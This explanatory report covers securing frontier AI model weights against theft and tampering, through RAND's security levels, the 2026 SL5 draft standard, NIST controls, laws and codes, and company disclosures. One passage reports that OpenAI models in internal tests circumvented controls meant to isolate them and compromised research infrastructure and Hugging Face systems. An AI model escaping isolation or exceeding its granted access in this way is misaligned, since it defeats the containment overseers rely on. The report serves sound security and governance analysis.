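SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. Under SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may access the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. By the first section's formula, cutting the number of people who can copy the hypothetical company's weights from 140 to 20 lowers the chance that a thief gets one of their logins from 13% to 2%.

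The output limit works because weights are large. RAND suggests, for instance, that each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 50 years to steal the invented company's 600-gigabyte file. But a compressed copy or part of the model might be enough for a thief, so RAND advises companies to assume the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need five years, and a group controlling 50 such accounts would need about five weeks. The limit therefore protects much better against one dishonest employee than against an attacker who has captured many accounts.

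It does not protect against tampering, because a harmful change travels in the other direction and can be tiny. Raising the filter threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 takes a few bytes. RAND left model integrity out of scope, although some of its measures help protect it. At SL3, for example, companies frequently compare their security software with a protected reference copy, much like the drift check described earlier. RAND notes that they could extend this check to the rest of the system.

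RAND's security levels leave very little room for break-glass access near the weights. At SL3, two people must approve every update to sensitive code, and RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this through a "force submit" feature or by editing files directly. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they happen. RAND counts any configuration that affects the system's security as sensitive, so replacing the login service's expired certificate overnight might have to wait for review. The 24-hour wait at SL4 stops an attacker who has captured several computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. It also delays urgent repairs, so if a bug in the interface let weights leak, the company would have to shut the interface down until the fix went through. At SL5, nobody can recover a lost key, and staff must follow the security rules even while the system is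 down.

The experts disagreed about much of this. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access falls to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore based its limits of 100, 50 and 20 on expert judgement, not on data about thefts. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the need for modern, well-run infrastructure and the value of confidential computing.

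Central storage also suits weights better than other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can reveal a valuable method in a short conversation.

### The SL5 standard of 2026

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include AI company managers, data-centre operators, chip makers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily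 endorse all of it.

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for a company that uses its models internally to automate AI research, on a network with no outside connections. The invented company could train and test models on such a network, but its 400 public servers couldn't be part of it.

Inside the network, the most sensitive models stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single building. Engineers must write, test and sign code outside the enclave, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. An attacker might still combine approved operations to leak the weights. For example, running an operation that returns one number from the model billions of times copies the whole file. The draft asks companies to prevent such combinations, perhaps by letting the chips run operations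 only in an approved order. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media.

Two people must authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a "custodian", the most thoroughly vetted of five grades of staff. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two custodians on site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires nine people on 40-hour weeks at each site, without allowing for holidays or illness.

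Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state. If such links can't be secured, training one model across several sites may be impossible. They haven't set figures for the output limits. They note that current AI chips lack some of the protections they want, and question whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its buildings. The draft treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat but contains no measures specific to it yet.

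It has no rule for emergency access either. It reproduces a warning that requiring two people may be risky when public safety depends on an immediate response, but includes no advice for that situation. Companies choose which commands need two people, so they could still let one person shut a model down.

### How NIST's controls match the mechanisms

The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This means it keeps NIST's wording and adds requirements for AI. Many of the controls correspond to mechanisms already described. The table also includes two SP 800-53 controls that are not in the draft, one on changes and one on emergency overrides.

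| NIST control | Key words | Mechanism at the invented company | In the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | "Enforce dual authorization" for chosen commands | A colleague approves a risky command in the proxy | Yes |
| CM-5(4) | "Enforce dual authorization for implementing changes" | The pipeline deploys only edits that a second person has approved | No |
| CM-7(5) | "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" | Servers run only code on a signed list | Yes |
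| SI-7(15) | "cryptographic mechanisms to authenticate" software | Servers check signatures on images | Yes |
| IA-3 | "Uniquely identify and authenticate" devices | Attestation, before the key service releases a key | Yes |
| AC-3(10) | "audited override of automated access control mechanisms" | Break-glass access | No |
| PM-12 | "cross-discipline insider threat incident handling team" | A central security group looks for misuse across teams | Yes |

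Of the controls in the table, CM-5(4) is the most important for change control because it covers the changes themselves. The draft omits it, but this may be temporary, since version 0.1 includes only measures that take years to prepare and later versions will build on existing government baselines. A company could also get much the same effect by listing production changes under AC-3(2).

NIST leaves blanks in its controls for each organisation to fill in. A company could satisfy AC-3(2) by requiring two people to approve deleting backups, while letting anyone change the safety filter without a second person. A claim to follow SP 800-53 is therefore hard to judge unless the company also publishes what it put in the blanks. NIST may fill in some of them itself in the overlays it is developing for AI, which will cover weights and configuration settings.

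### Laws and codes in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Theft of weights | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary | Detailed measures | Measures against sabotage, including checks on training data |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework for securing unreleased weights | The framework also covers unauthorised modification of those weights |
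| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Broadly follows California | Broadly follows California |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Safeguards against theft and unauthorised access | Safeguards against tampering with weights |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Access controls for models and other assets | A log of changes to system prompts, and hashes of model files |

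Europe's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets out one way to do this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission enforces them from 2 August 2026. Developers who don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may shape expectations outside Europe.

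Companies that sign the code must keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights. They must review who has access at least every six months, check the backgrounds of people who may get access, and limit how many people can use the weights without a restricted interface. The code sets no maximum and doesn't list approval by a second person among its measures. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose if they justify the change to the EU's AI Office. They must explain how far their security follows guidance such as RAND's report.

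The code deals with changes to a model mainly through reporting. Developers give the AI Office the system prompt and explain why the model's risks are acceptable. If they plan a change that would seriously undermine that explanation, they must reassess the risks and update their report before releasing the change. This requirement covers planned changes, and an employee who secretly edits a prompt won't file a report first, although the AI Office could later compare the live prompt with the one it received.

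The American state laws mention tampering more directly. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that Illinois will require safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. But these safeguards again protect the weights. The person who altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 didn't need to touch them, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still have the same incident. Of the rules in the table, the British code of January 2025 comes closest to addressing this problem. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical standard, and both call for developers to keep an audit log of changes to system prompts. A log helps investigators after a change, but it doesn't stop one person from making it.

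The US federal government reviews new frontier models under a voluntary process. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers change control.

### What companies disclose

AI companies describe their controls but rarely publish figures that would let outsiders judge them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting weights in data centres, said that companies don't disclose how they rank on RAND's security levels. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids.

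| Company | Second person | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Required for access to weights (2025) | Temporary access with a stated reason, but the security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" |
| OpenAI | Required for access to stored weights and for infrastructure changes in its research systems (2024) | Access expires unless someone renews it |
| Google | Required for many production changes, in its general infrastructure | Most staff have no command-line access to production (2024) |
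| xAI | No rule for prompt changes in its 2026 framework | Role-based access |

The Google entries describe company-wide systems and don't show which of these controls apply to Gemini. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field and don't show which level Google has reached.

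Sharing model weights with partners complicates security. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that in October 2023 OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. RAND's SL3 bars outside services from accessing weights, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet SL4. A company that offers its model through three clouds has to secure it in all of them, or rely on designs such as Mantle that keep the cloud provider's staff out.

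The public learns little from outside security tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists regular independent audits among its security controls. The EU code calls for outside security reviews only where they are appropriate and a company's own expertise is inadequate. Companies send any reports from these reviews to the AI Office, but the reviewers control publication and the companies can protect confidential information.

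OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal tests the company's models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them" and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the accident is weak evidence of how its public products would behave. It does show that the isolation around the research systems was weaker than OpenAI had believed. Readers could not have learned this from the company's 2024 description of the same kind of systems, which listed the controls but not how well they had held up under attack.

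### Promises that leave out insiders

Anthropic narrowed its insider commitment in May 2025, about a week before it put the stricter security standard into effect. The commitment no longer covered the "sophisticated insiders" described earlier, who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accused the company of quietly weakening its standard so that it could meet its own requirements. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt replied that outsiders couldn't check that claim, because the company hadn't said how many employees it excluded or what counted as a system that processes weights.

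The words "can request" could make the excluded group large. Suppose all 140 of the invented company's engineers are eligible for a four-hour role on the weight servers, but only one or two hold it at any moment. Temporary access has made the company much safer, yet the promise excludes all 140 engineers. To make such a promise meaningful, a company would have to publish the number of eligible people or at least an upper limit.

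There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's position. People who maintain the weight servers are very hard to stop, and a company shouldn't promise protection it can't deliver. The exclusion still leaves the second person's authorisation in place. Anthropic also still promises to stop many outside criminals, who may steal an employee's login. Any defence that works against a stolen login also hinders an employee who misuses their own, though less, because the employee holds the physical security key, knows the system and can give a believable reason for the request.

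Still, RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so the exclusion leaves a gap. Companies that sign the EU code must also consider insiders when they decide which attackers to defend against. The code doesn't specify which insiders, so a company may be able to keep an exclusion like Anthropic's if it can justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic moved further away from fixed promises in February 2026, when it rewrote its scaling policy and turned many of its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that one company can't meet some of them alone, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. This is a fair reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker one for leaving out easier measures, such as publishing how many people can request access to the weights.

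### Slower research and the case for starting early

The higher levels would slow research considerably. Much popular software for debugging models or studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, which SL3 no longer allows. At SL4, common machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass the security review because they depend on so much outside code. A company would have to harden them at great effort or write its own. Researchers also couldn't try an idea immediately in a weight enclave, because every piece of code must be tested and signed first. The two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face incident suggests that such delays are a real burden.

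RAND's limits on how many people have access also reduce how many can respond to a fault, but they leave enough people to do so. Suppose an emergency needs two authorised people and each has a 30% chance of being reachable. If five people are authorised, there is a 53% chance of reaching fewer than two. With 20, RAND's limit for people who can copy weights, the chance is under 1%. Waiting times, particularly the 24 hours for changes to the weight interface, are likely to cause more trouble than staff numbers.

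Long lead times are also the main argument for starting now. Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins, and secure buildings take years to plan and construct. A company that waits until a hostile state is trying to steal its model can't get either in time. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already finished the slow work. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national programme with the same goal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The programme would cover malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

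The preparation may be wasted if models never become valuable enough to attract such attacks, or if smaller models with the same abilities make output limits useless. A company can reduce that risk by starting with measures that are useful either way. For example, the invented company could cut the number of people who can copy its weights from 140 to 20 within weeks. Its second approval for prompt and filter changes is another such measure, which RAND's levels don't specifically include and which costs far less than a shielded building. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, and starting early only on the parts of higher levels that take longest.
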